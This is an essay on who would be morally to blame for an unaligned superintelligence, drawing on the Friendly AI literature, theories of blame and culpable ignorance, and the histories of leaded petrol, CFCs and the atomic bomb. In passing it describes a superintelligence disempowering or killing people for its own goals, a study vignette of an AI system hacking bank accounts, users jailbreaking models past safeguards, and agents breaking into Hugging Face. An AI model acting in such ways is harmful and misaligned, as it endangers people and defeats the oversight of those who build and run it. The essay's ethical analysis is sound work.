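# Who would be to blame for an unaligned superintelligence? The moral responsibility of those who build advanced AI

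## The argument that an AI catastrophe would be a human failure, and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying to. Such a system would be unaligned if its goals conflicted with what its makers, or people in general, want and need. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a superintelligence that was indifferent to people might push them aside or kill them while pursuing something else. Some researchers think this is the most likely result of building one with methods like today's. Others find the scenario far-fetched.

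If an AI catastrophe happened, would it be a misfortune, like an earthquake, or somebody's fault? The question does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is. One answer is that it would be a moral failure by the people who built the AI.

1. A superintelligence will exist only if people build it.
2. Those people can foresee that it may be unaligned and may do great harm.
3. They could refrain from building it, or take more care in building it.
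4. Harm that is foreseeable and avoidable is the fault of those who cause it.
5. So if an unaligned superintelligence did great harm, the harm would be its makers' fault.

This argument is a reconstruction. The early literature on AI safety contains most of its parts, and one passage that comes close to its conclusion, but not the whole argument.

The chain holds only if the same people appear in every link, and in practice they may not. The researcher who foresees the danger may have no power to stop the project, and the executive who could stop it may not believe the researcher. Ethicists use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding anyone to blame when many people each contributed a little. Some writers respond by spreading the responsibility over everybody. *It's Not the AI* (2025), a set of ten commandments for the use of AI, concludes that things are up to "each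 of us", not the AI. As an account of who would be to blame for a superintelligence, this is too lenient on the comparatively few people who decide whether to build one, though it may be sound advice for someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

The clause "refrain, or take more care" contains two different charges. If more care would have prevented the disaster, the fault is careless work, and a careful team is not to blame. But if no amount of care would have been enough, the fault is going ahead at all, and even the most conscientious safety team shares it.

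The principle that people are at fault for the foreseeable and avoidable harm they cause holds only when they lack adequate justification. A surgeon foresees the scar and could avoid it by not operating, and a ladder manufacturer knows that some buyers will fall, but neither is at fault for that reason alone. The expected benefits of AI therefore count in its developers' defence. Nicholas Agar, in *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, argues that fear of very improbable harms should not delay those benefits. His argument depends on the harms being very improbable, which his opponents deny. Even a small chance of killing everyone would need a great deal of justification, especially to people who never agreed to take the risk.

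The appeal to benefits has another weakness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal study of crimes that AI agents commit or arrange, warns against presuming that developers can predict the good their systems will do while their lawyers argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Developers do have some defense, since they design for the benefits, while harms can arise in many ways. But a developer who uses a forecast to justify a risk can hardly claim, once the harm occurs, that forecasting was impossible.

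### An asteroid and a machine

Much of the argument's strength comes from a comparison with natural disasters. Nobody makes an asteroid or sends it toward Earth, whereas a superintelligence would result from a long series of decisions about funding, design, testing and release, each of which somebody could have made differently.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, over the following hundred years. He put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together and about 1 in 6 from human causes, including about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI alone. These figures are his judgments, not measured frequencies. He thought the danger came overwhelmingly from what people do, but his estimates don't settle any question of blame.

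Whether a disaster has a human origin does not settle whether anyone is to blame for it. Suppose astronomers spotted an asteroid twenty years before impact, and the governments able to deflect it argued over the cost until it struck. Nobody would have caused the asteroid to come, but the survivors would have good reason to blame those governments. And if a bridge falls in a kind of wind that no engineer of its day understood, its fall may be nobody's fault, even though people built it. A human origin does guarantee that people made decisions, and others can examine their reasons.

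*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that when a human action and a natural event both contribute to an outcome, people tend to pick out the free and deliberate human action as the cause. The paper's own experiments suggest that people treat an AI system differently from a natural event. In the first, 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money and a system that then hacked bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the system an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking himself, and their average ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the system.

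A further experiment added the system's developer to the story. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the theft despite the developer's distance from it, and they then gave less causal weight to the user but no less to the AI. The participants were British and American internet users responding to an invented bank theft, and people can be wrong about blame. Still, their responses show that common sense partly supports the view of an AI disaster as a human failure, and that people also readily blame the machine.

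### Early statements in the Friendly AI literature

In 2001, J. Storrs Hall, an early writer on machine ethics, described the default view that machines had changed how easily people did things but not who was responsible for doing them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the founding text on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has far surpassed human ability. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity".

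Yudkowsky rejected the film plot in which machines rebel out of resentment. He argued that resentment and selfishness are complicated products of human evolution and will not appear in source code by themselves. He asked where an AI would get goals of its own. If he is right, a hostile superintelligence is unlike a child who turns out badly despite a decent upbringing, because its goals result from something its builders did or failed to do. The argument that a catastrophe would be a human failure needs this link between the builders and the harm. But his point only partly fits current systems, because developers now train them on huge quantities of data instead of writing out their goals, and the results can surprise the developers.

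In 2001 Yudkowsky took the opposite view on whether AI's makers could refrain from building it. He was answering Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called the year before for "relinquishment", the deliberate abandonment of certain technologies. Joy kept writing that "we" must give them up, and Yudkowsky objected that humanity has no such unity. He argued that if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computing power would keep growing until AI was within reach of the countries that had not complied, then of smaller factions, and eventually of a lone hacker in a basement. He also opposed regulation, because he expected legislators to enforce unworkable theories of safety. He thought the risk could not be eliminated and that humanity would face it whenever the first greater-than-human mind appeared. A builder who accepted all this would be responsible for any failure to build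 AI well, but hardly for the decision to build it. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind, and he and Nate Soares argue for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

The passage that comes closest to an accusation is in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter distinguishes philosophical failure, where the builders aim at the wrong thing, from technical failure, where they aim at the right thing but the system does something else. To illustrate philosophical failure, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who build their favourite political system, such as communism or libertarianism, into an AI, sincerely believing that utopia will follow. He wrote that one could see this as a moral failure by someone who trusted himself too much and would not consider that he might be mistaken,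 then moved on to a technical description of the same error. His moral charge applies to overconfident builders, not to everyone who builds AI.

It is harder to blame anyone for technical failure, because the experts disagreed about what would fail. Yudkowsky's example was a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard that described AI in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter that Yudkowsky had confused a general framework, which separates an AI's motives from its means, with a single algorithm. A builder at the time could have cited a competent expert for either view, so it is harder to blame the builder for picking the wrong design, but easier to blame anyone who proceeded as if the question were settled.

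In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011), Charles T. Rubin doubted that any good could come of making machines more responsible so that people could be less so. He objected to the goal itself, so his objection would apply even if the engineering were perfect.

### Four things that "responsible" can mean

The argument seems simple largely because the word "responsible" covers several different relations between a person and a harm. If a man burns garden waste and the fire spreads to his neighbour's shed, he has caused the loss of the shed, but whether he deserves blame depends on what he knew and what he could have done. He may owe his neighbour a new shed even if he took every precaution, because the law sometimes imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. A passer-by who sees the sparks and has a hose to hand has a duty to act,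 even though she did not start the fire.

The passer-by's duty is a forward-looking responsibility to make sure that something happens, or does not, whoever caused the danger. Blame is backward-looking because it concerns what someone has already done. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, divide backward-looking responsibility into blameworthiness, accountability and liability. In their usage, someone is accountable if they had the role of bringing something about or preventing it. Liability is the duty to put things right, and someone can be liable without being at all to blame. Lima and Cha note that Volvo promised to accept liability for its self-driving cars, which committed the company to pay without admitting guilt.

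People who use the word "responsible" seldom say which sense they mean. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment from an anonymous expert who rated the developers of general-purpose AI "primarily responsible" because they design and train the models that shape how AI behaves. Taken alone, the phrase could mean that developers should prevent the harm, should pay for it, or would deserve the blame.

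The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that the distinction between causing a harm and being responsible for it should matter much less than it does. On his theory of distributed moral responsibility, many small, morally neutral actions can add up to a harmful result, and everyone who causally contributed is then fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Good reasons can override this default. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which applies the theory to people who build AI hacking tools, raises the obvious difficulty that blaming people for results they could not reasonably have foreseen, even with proper diligence, backdates their accountability to a time when they lacked the knowledge or the power to act on it. Floridi's default is useful for getting a large group to prevent or repair a harm, but it is too coarse as a measure of guilt,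 because it initially holds the supplier of a cooling fan as responsible as the head of the laboratory.

Forward-looking duties rest on other grounds, which philosophers usually take to be a person's ability to affect the outcome and the position from which that person can act. Those who build advanced AI have much of this ability and are well placed to use it, since outsiders understand the technology less well and cannot change it from within. Forward-looking responsibility also has a practical advantage here, because no one would be left to pass judgment if a superintelligence killed everyone. Any effect the idea of blame has in preventing such an event must come from influencing what people do beforehand.

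### What blame requires

Lima and Cha list five conditions that philosophers have proposed for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Freedom here means control, the ability to have done otherwise.

Moral agency is the capacity to understand moral reasons and act on them. Engineers and executives have it. Companies are a harder case. Lima and Cha treat them as collections of moral agents, not as agents in their own right, while other philosophers hold that an organised group with decision-making rules can form aims and act on them as a group agent. Lima and Cha deny moral agency to AI because it does not understand what it does. A superintelligence might understand, since it could presumably follow a moral argument better than any philosopher, whether or not it acted on it. But blaming the machine would not clear its makers, just as blaming a known arsonist does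 not clear the person who gave him the matches.

The makers must also have helped cause the harm. Their lawyers may argue that something later broke the causal chain, such as a user "jailbreaking" the model, or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only where the trick was sophisticated, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. The lawyers may also argue that the machine itself broke the chain, by learning behaviour that nobody programmed into it. Some philosophers conclude that such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no human can fairly be blamed for it.

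Whether the makers had the knowledge required for blame depends on whether they could foresee the kind of harm, even if they could not foresee the details. A superintelligence might do harm by means that nobody now understands, and its makers could truthfully say that they never imagined it. But a keeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is not excused because he could not predict whom the tiger would bite. There is evidence that at least some makers could foresee the kind of harm. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on how courts might trace fault through AI systems, notes that American product liability law already accepts a company's internal safety reports as evidence of what it knew or could foresee. A maker who knew nothing may still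 be at fault if the ignorance was culpable, meaning that it came from an earlier failure for which the maker is to blame.

Control comes in degrees. The head of a company can halt a project, while a junior engineer can refuse to work on it, at some personal sacrifice, but the project will probably go on. The most contested point in the argument is whether either of them is less to blame if someone else would have done the same work.

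Wrongdoing is the condition that justified risks fail to meet, and it is where the dispute over AI's benefits belongs.

### Intention, recklessness and negligence

People can meet these conditions in more than one way, and how badly they have behaved depends largely on their state of mind. If the man with the bonfire lights it in order to burn down the shed, he acts with intention. If he notices the wind blowing towards the shed but lights the fire anyway because he wants to finish before supper, he is reckless. He does not want the shed to burn, but he has knowingly taken an unjustified risk with someone else's property. If he never thinks about the wind, though any reasonable person would have, he is negligent. And if he checks the forecast and keeps a hose beside him, and a freak gust still carries the fire to the shed, he has caused its loss but deserves little or no blame.

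The serious charge against AI companies is recklessness, since hardly anyone suggests that they intend a catastrophe. The charge applies best to builders who have described the danger themselves and carried on. They have to reply that the risk is justified because it is small, because the benefits are large, or because it is better for a more careful builder to lead than a less careful one. They may also point to their compliance with professional standards and voluntary codes, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recognises as a possible defence against a charge of recklessness. The strength of that defence depends on who wrote the standards and whether those standards addressed the danger in question.

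Negligence is the natural charge against a builder who never took the danger seriously. Experts are held to a higher legal standard than ordinary users, but according to the same legal study, negligence could be hard to prove against an AI developer because an autonomous system may do harm in ways that are difficult to predict. A builder also has a psychological excuse, since Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have often played down catastrophic risks. They cite Chernobyl and the *Titanic*, where people struggled to believe in the disaster even after it had begun. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, argues that the many contingencies in their predictions badly weaken their case, but it takes this historical claim seriously and asks why so many of the industry's leaders are pressing ahead at full speed. If this tendency is real, it explains a builder's blindness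 but does not fully excuse it. Surgeons are expected to count the swabs because they know that tired surgeons miss things, and a builder who knows that people dismiss unthinkable disasters likewise has reason to let somebody else check.

### Where the cases put pressure on the argument

No one has yet built an unaligned superintelligence, so the premises need testing on older technologies, present companies, a danger that nearly everyone has helped create, and hypothetical builders.

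| Case | The part of the argument it tests | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol and CFCs | The makers can foresee the harm | What an inventor could have known, and when ignorance is itself a fault |
| The atomic bomb | The makers could refrain | Scientists foresaw the danger and had what seemed strong reasons to continue |
| Flu viruses altered in the laboratory | Fault attaches to harm | Whether exposing others to a risk is wrong even if nothing happens |
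| The Uber test-car death of 2018 | The makers cause the harm | Whether a learning machine breaks the link to the people behind it |
| The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents | Harm of this kind is somebody's fault | Who accepts blame, and who pays, after a real failure of control |
| The companies racing to build superintelligence | The makers could refrain | Whether it matters that a rival would go ahead |
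| Climate change | There is a definite "they" who are at fault | Whether humanity as a whole can bear blame |
| Imagined builders | Foreseeable and avoidable harm is the makers' fault | Whether a team that took every care, and failed, did wrong |

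## Leaded petrol and CFCs: what an inventor could have known

Thomas Midgley (1889–1944), an American engineer, played a leading part in two inventions that did harm around the world. In 1921 his group at General Motors found that a lead compound would stop petrol engines from knocking. Some years later he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases for refrigerators. Chemists discovered long afterwards that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Since the same man worked on both inventions, any difference in blame depends mostly on what he and his employers could have known at the time.

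### Lead in petrol before 1925

An engine knocks when its fuel burns much too fast, and knocking kept car makers from building more efficient engines. Adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knocking and cost about a penny (Kovarik, *Ethyl*, 2005). Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The following year, General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey were selling it through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

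Everyone involved knew that lead was a poison. Doctors had described its effects on workers for centuries, and the physician Alice Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois. But nobody had tested whether the small amounts in exhaust would harm people who lived or worked near traffic.

Several scientists thought leaded petrol might harm the public. In October 1922, before the first sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how one of the Service's own directors advised against an investigation, because it might take a year and ordinary use would show soon enough whether the fuel was dangerous. The Surgeon General then put the question to DuPont. Midgley replied that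 it had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". The companies were still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

Midgley's reply is damaging because it shows that he had heard the question, thought it serious and had no evidence for his answer. General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the matter, but the contracts gave the companies more and more control. The last one required the Bureau to submit its papers to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publication.

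Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 people in the section that processed tetraethyl lead suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Midgley washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters to show that it was safe, and blamed the deaths on the workers' carelessness. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

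The deaths are strong evidence that the companies failed to protect their workers. DuPont engineers had visited the plant that September and found its precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company report that Kovarik quotes. The deaths are weaker evidence of danger to the public, who breathed exhaust but never handled the concentrated liquid. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it saw little danger in the streets, but Hamilton and other critics pointed out that the experimenters had kept their animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust build up.

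### The Surgeon General's conference

Ethyl stopped its sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the companies and their critics together in Washington. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told them that no federal law gave his service authority over the shipment of such a substance, even if it proved harmful.

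Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases, was the fuel's best-known opponent. In a speech the month before, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. At the conference he argued that many Americans already carried lead in their bodies, so a little more could make large numbers of them ill. He also said that the makers had asked him to investigate in March 1922, and that he had been willing if he could work freely, but they had dropped the matter.

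Hamilton told the conference that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that seldom produced striking symptoms. A company might control conditions inside a factory, she said, "But how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find something else. She pointed out that during the First World War, when Britain badly needed fighter planes, it had still replaced a poisonous varnish used on them after only 12 deaths.

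The companies had some respectable support. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, reported on interviews with 170 people in Detroit who had handled the fuel or its concentrate for 11 months on average. Hardly any of them had felt ill effects, apart from temporary burning and blotches on the skin, and he saw nothing in the statistics of the large cities to justify a ban. Henderson answered that hardly one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. If he was right, the results of such a survey would have looked much the same whether the fuel was safe or not.

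Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, and Haven Emerson, a public health professor at Columbia, disagreed less about the evidence on tetraethyl lead than about what to do while that evidence was missing. Howard called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and he said that facts, not fears, should decide whether to give it up. Emerson wanted to bar the sale of any possibly dangerous new chemical until someone had proved it harmless.

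The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts. Its seven members oversaw a study of 252 men in Ohio, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not. In January 1926 Howell, Chesley and colleagues concluded in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. They also warned that they had studied few people for a short time, that longer use might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

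The government never carried out the follow-up studies, Rosner and Markowitz found, and Ethyl paid for the later research, much of it done by its own medical director, Robert Kehoe. The committee's report gives the companies a fair defence for resuming sales in 1926, since outside experts had investigated and not recommended a ban. But the same experts had asked the government to keep studying the risks, so the defence weakens with every year that the companies relied on the permission without that study. The poor instruments of the time also excuse some of the companies' ignorance, though not their confidence that leaded petrol was safe. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the ability to measure small enough quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

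### How much harm the lead did

In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had kept finding lead contamination while trying to date the Earth, wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. The United States had taken leaded petrol off the market by 1986, and other countries followed. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths and lasting damage to children's brains to the fuel, and adds that no level of lead is now thought safe.

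*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that, as of 2015, Americans had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or between two and three points per person. It estimates each generation's exposure by combining national surveys of lead in blood with census, mortality and historical petrol data. For the decades before the blood surveys began, exposure had to be inferred from petrol use. The total also includes the effects of lead from other sources, such as paint, so Midgley's invention did not cause all of the loss.

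### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could kill if they leaked. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had already prepared a CFC, and Midgley's group recognised that it could be used as a refrigerant. CFCs did not burn and were far less toxic than the older gases, so the group succeeded in its aim of making household refrigerators safer.

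Nobody described the danger to the ozone layer until 1974, thirty years after Midgley's death. That year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom is still free after it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can go on to destroy many thousands more. Ozone screens out much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

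A year earlier, the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, had written that they posed no conceivable hazard. If a specialist measuring the gases saw no danger in 1973, one can hardly blame Midgley for missing it around 1930.

After 1974 the manufacturers could not plead ignorance. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. The industry paid for research, and argued that the theory was unproved and regulation premature. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers and users then organised against further limits, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. The manufacturers had some scientific grounds for doubt, because official estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell during those years. But in 1985 British researchers reported a severe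 seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. DuPont did not promise to give up CFCs altogether until 1988.

### What a person has to know to deserve blame

Philosophers call this requirement the knowledge condition, or epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things people may need to be aware of to deserve blame: what they are doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences may be, and that they could do something else.

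Midgley had no idea what his work on CFCs would lead to and no reason to suspect it. According to Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, hardly anyone disputes that blameless ignorance of the facts is an excuse.

Midgley had ample warning that leaded petrol was dangerous, though nobody in 1925 foresaw that it would lower intelligence across whole generations. Philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Some hold that people are to blame for a result only if they believed that exactly that kind of harm could follow, while others think it is enough to have believed that someone might be harmed. On the stricter view, Midgley is to blame only for the kinds of poisoning he had heard about, and not for the lost IQ points. That seems too lenient, as it would be for the keeper who left the tiger's cage open.

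Midgley also knew of alternatives. In a 1922 paper he noted that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, yet in April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Kovarik calls this deceit. Charles Kettering, Midgley's superior, was more careful at the conference. He conceded that alcohols prevented knocking but said this did not hold for most ordinary petrol. Whether alcohol could have replaced lead at a tolerable price is still debated, but a company that knows of a safer, more expensive substitute cannot say that it had no choice.

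### Clifford's shipowner and culpable ignorance

Suppose, though, that Midgley and his colleagues sincerely believed the streets would be safe. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford tells a story that fits them well. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about it, but repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts by telling himself that it has come home safely from many voyages and that Providence will surely protect the families on board. He sincerely believes the ship is sound by the time it sails, but it sinks, and he collects the insurance.

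Clifford judged the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him. Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. Midgley offered reporters evidence much like the ship's earlier safe voyages when he told them that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product for over a year without a report of ill effects. Such a short record is weak evidence of safety for a poison that builds up slowly.

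Holly Smith, an American philosopher, gave a more exact account of such cases in 1983. She used the term "benighting act" for something a person does, or fails to do, that leaves him unaware that his later conduct is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a man who works at a gym and throws away the operating manual unread. Later he presses a button he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it, and breaks her arm. His ignorance of what the button did excuses him only if he was not to blame for it, and that depends on what he did with the manual. Most philosophers think culpable ignorance is at best a partial excuse, although some, including Smith, have questioned this.

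The lead companies did several things that could count as benighting acts. They dropped Henderson's inquiry when he asked for independence, and they obtained a veto over the government's research. After 1926 they let their own employee take over the investigation that the committee had wanted the government to continue.

### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have used the same idea to argue that people hardly ever deserve blame for what they do in ignorance. Suppose the man at the gym threw the manual away without realising that it mattered whether he read it. He is then to blame for throwing it away only if some earlier fault explains his ignorance. People cannot simply decide what to believe, so that fault must be something he did. If he did that in ignorance too, there must be a still earlier fault, and so on back to an act that he knew at the time to be wrong, all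 things considered, and did anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement.

Zimmerman and Rosen think wrongdoing seldom begins this way, and Rosen adds that outsiders can hardly ever tell when it has. They also apply the argument to moral ignorance. In their view, a man who knows he is hurting someone but was brought up to think it permissible has the same excuse as the man who mistook the button.

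Howard told the conference, "We can not justify ourselves in our consciences if we abandon the thing." If he meant it, he thought that stopping would be wrong, and on the regress argument he is not to blame for the poisoning unless he had earlier done something that he knew to be wrong and that led to this belief. The veto over the Bureau of Mines might qualify, but he might equally have regarded it as ordinary commercial prudence. On this argument, therefore, whoever is most convinced of his own case has the best excuse, and Clifford's shipowner would be excused unless he knew at the time that it was wrong to stifle his doubts.

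### Replies from FitzPatrick and Sher

Many philosophers take a result like this as a sign that one of the premises is false. William FitzPatrick rejects the claim that blame must trace back to a knowing wrong. His example is Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who ruins people by ruthless methods that he sincerely regards as aggressive but fair. Potter had the intelligence and the opportunity to learn better, but didn't because of arrogance, dismissiveness, lack of curiosity and similar vices. FitzPatrick holds that Potter is therefore to blame for his ignorance, and so for what he did because of it, even if he never noticed that he was neglecting a duty to think.

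Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect Potter to reform, because Potter sees nothing to correct. People can act only on the reasons they can see, and the criticisms look irrelevant to him. Even if this objection excuses Potter, it does little to excuse the lead companies. They could see reasons to investigate, since General Motors itself approached Henderson and told the Surgeon General that the question was serious.

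George Sher goes further and denies that blame requires awareness at all. He imagines Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. The errand usually takes a few minutes, but this time a dispute at the school keeps her for hours. She forgets the dog and comes back to find it unconscious. She meant no harm, and she did nothing wrong beforehand that would explain why she forgot. Yet most people think she is to blame, which Sher explains by saying that she should have remembered and was able to.

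But remembering happens to people, and Alessandra could not choose to remember what was not in her mind. Sher accepts this and gives up the assumption that blame always requires control. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that the intuition that she is to blame is mistaken, and that people see the suffering dog and wrongly infer that she did not care enough. Experiments by Samuel Murray and colleagues count against that explanation, since participants judged responsibility mainly by whether the person had a proper opportunity to remember.

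We can judge Midgley's case without settling Alessandra's, because he didn't forget anything, and the companies had money, laboratories and two years' notice. Sher's test is what someone could and should have known from the evidence available. Under that test, Midgley is to blame for the leaded petrol but not for the CFCs, which is intuitively the right answer for both.

### Which of the two AI resembles

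Several of the people building advanced AI have written publicly about its danger, some with estimates of its probability. They therefore cannot plead ignorance, as Midgley could for CFCs. They also differ from the lead companies, which denied a risk that outsiders repeatedly warned them about. They most resemble the CFC manufacturers between 1974 and 1987, who knew of a serious hypothesis that CFCs were harmful and kept selling them while waiting for better evidence.

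A developer can reply that a published warning that a technology might kill everyone does not establish that it will. Lead had been poisoning people for two thousand years before anyone put it in petrol, and Molina and Rowland could base their warning about CFCs on known chemical reactions. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and competent researchers disagree about whether one would be unaligned.

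This is a good reply to the charge that developers *know* they will cause a disaster, but blame does not require knowledge. Rosen himself gives the example of Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead, and puts it in his wife's tea. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman had no good grounds for thinking it was poison, so he did not know that it was, but he is no less to blame. The comparison has limits, since Dorfman wanted his wife dead and believed the powder would kill her, whereas AI developers don't want a disaster and believe only that their work might cause one.

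Alexander Guerrero's view fits them better. He argues that people who are unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for doing it, even when their uncertainty is not their fault, because not knowing how much harm they may do is itself a reason for restraint. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency took a similar position in 1972, when it proposed limits on lead in petrol and held that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm.

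A developer might accept all this and still believe that building is right because the benefits justify the risk. Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse a developer who sincerely believed this, even one who had published a good deal about the danger, unless the belief resulted from something the developer did while knowing it was wrong. For Clifford and FitzPatrick, it matters how the developer formed the belief. Outsiders cannot know what a developer thinks, but they can find out who pays for the safety research and whether the company can stop its publication.

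## The atomic bomb: scientists who foresaw the danger and had to decide whether to go on

Unlike the lead companies, the physicists who built the first atomic bomb investigated the worst result they could think of before they risked it. They worked for the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme that the United States ran with British and Canadian help. General Leslie Groves led it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The scientists knew their work was dangerous, so any blame they deserve depends on whether they had good enough reasons to go on.

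### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

An atomic bomb releases energy through fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, which joins light nuclei, also releases energy but needs enormous heat to start. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested that an atomic bomb might supply that heat, and Edward Teller took up the idea. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among the theorists who met at Berkeley in July 1942 to work on it. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts that Teller also raised the possibility that the bomb might fuse hydrogen in the air and the sea, and that the energy released might fuse more of it until the whole atmosphere had burned.

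The fullest surviving answer is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It deals mainly with nitrogen, the most common gas in the air. A fusion reaction could spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. Each fusion would release energy and speed up the nuclei nearby. But fast nuclei pass much of their energy to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next region. The three physicists calculated the rates of energy gain and loss and found that the losses always exceeded the gains.

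They deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used a figure about sixteen times the highest that experimenters had found for neutrons striking nitrogen. Even then the reaction could not sustain itself, although the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Above a hundred billion degrees, the energy losses were less than three times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram of it underwent fission, according to the figures in *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026). In the large ball of hot air needed for ignition, the radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy, an effect named after Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in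 Chicago.

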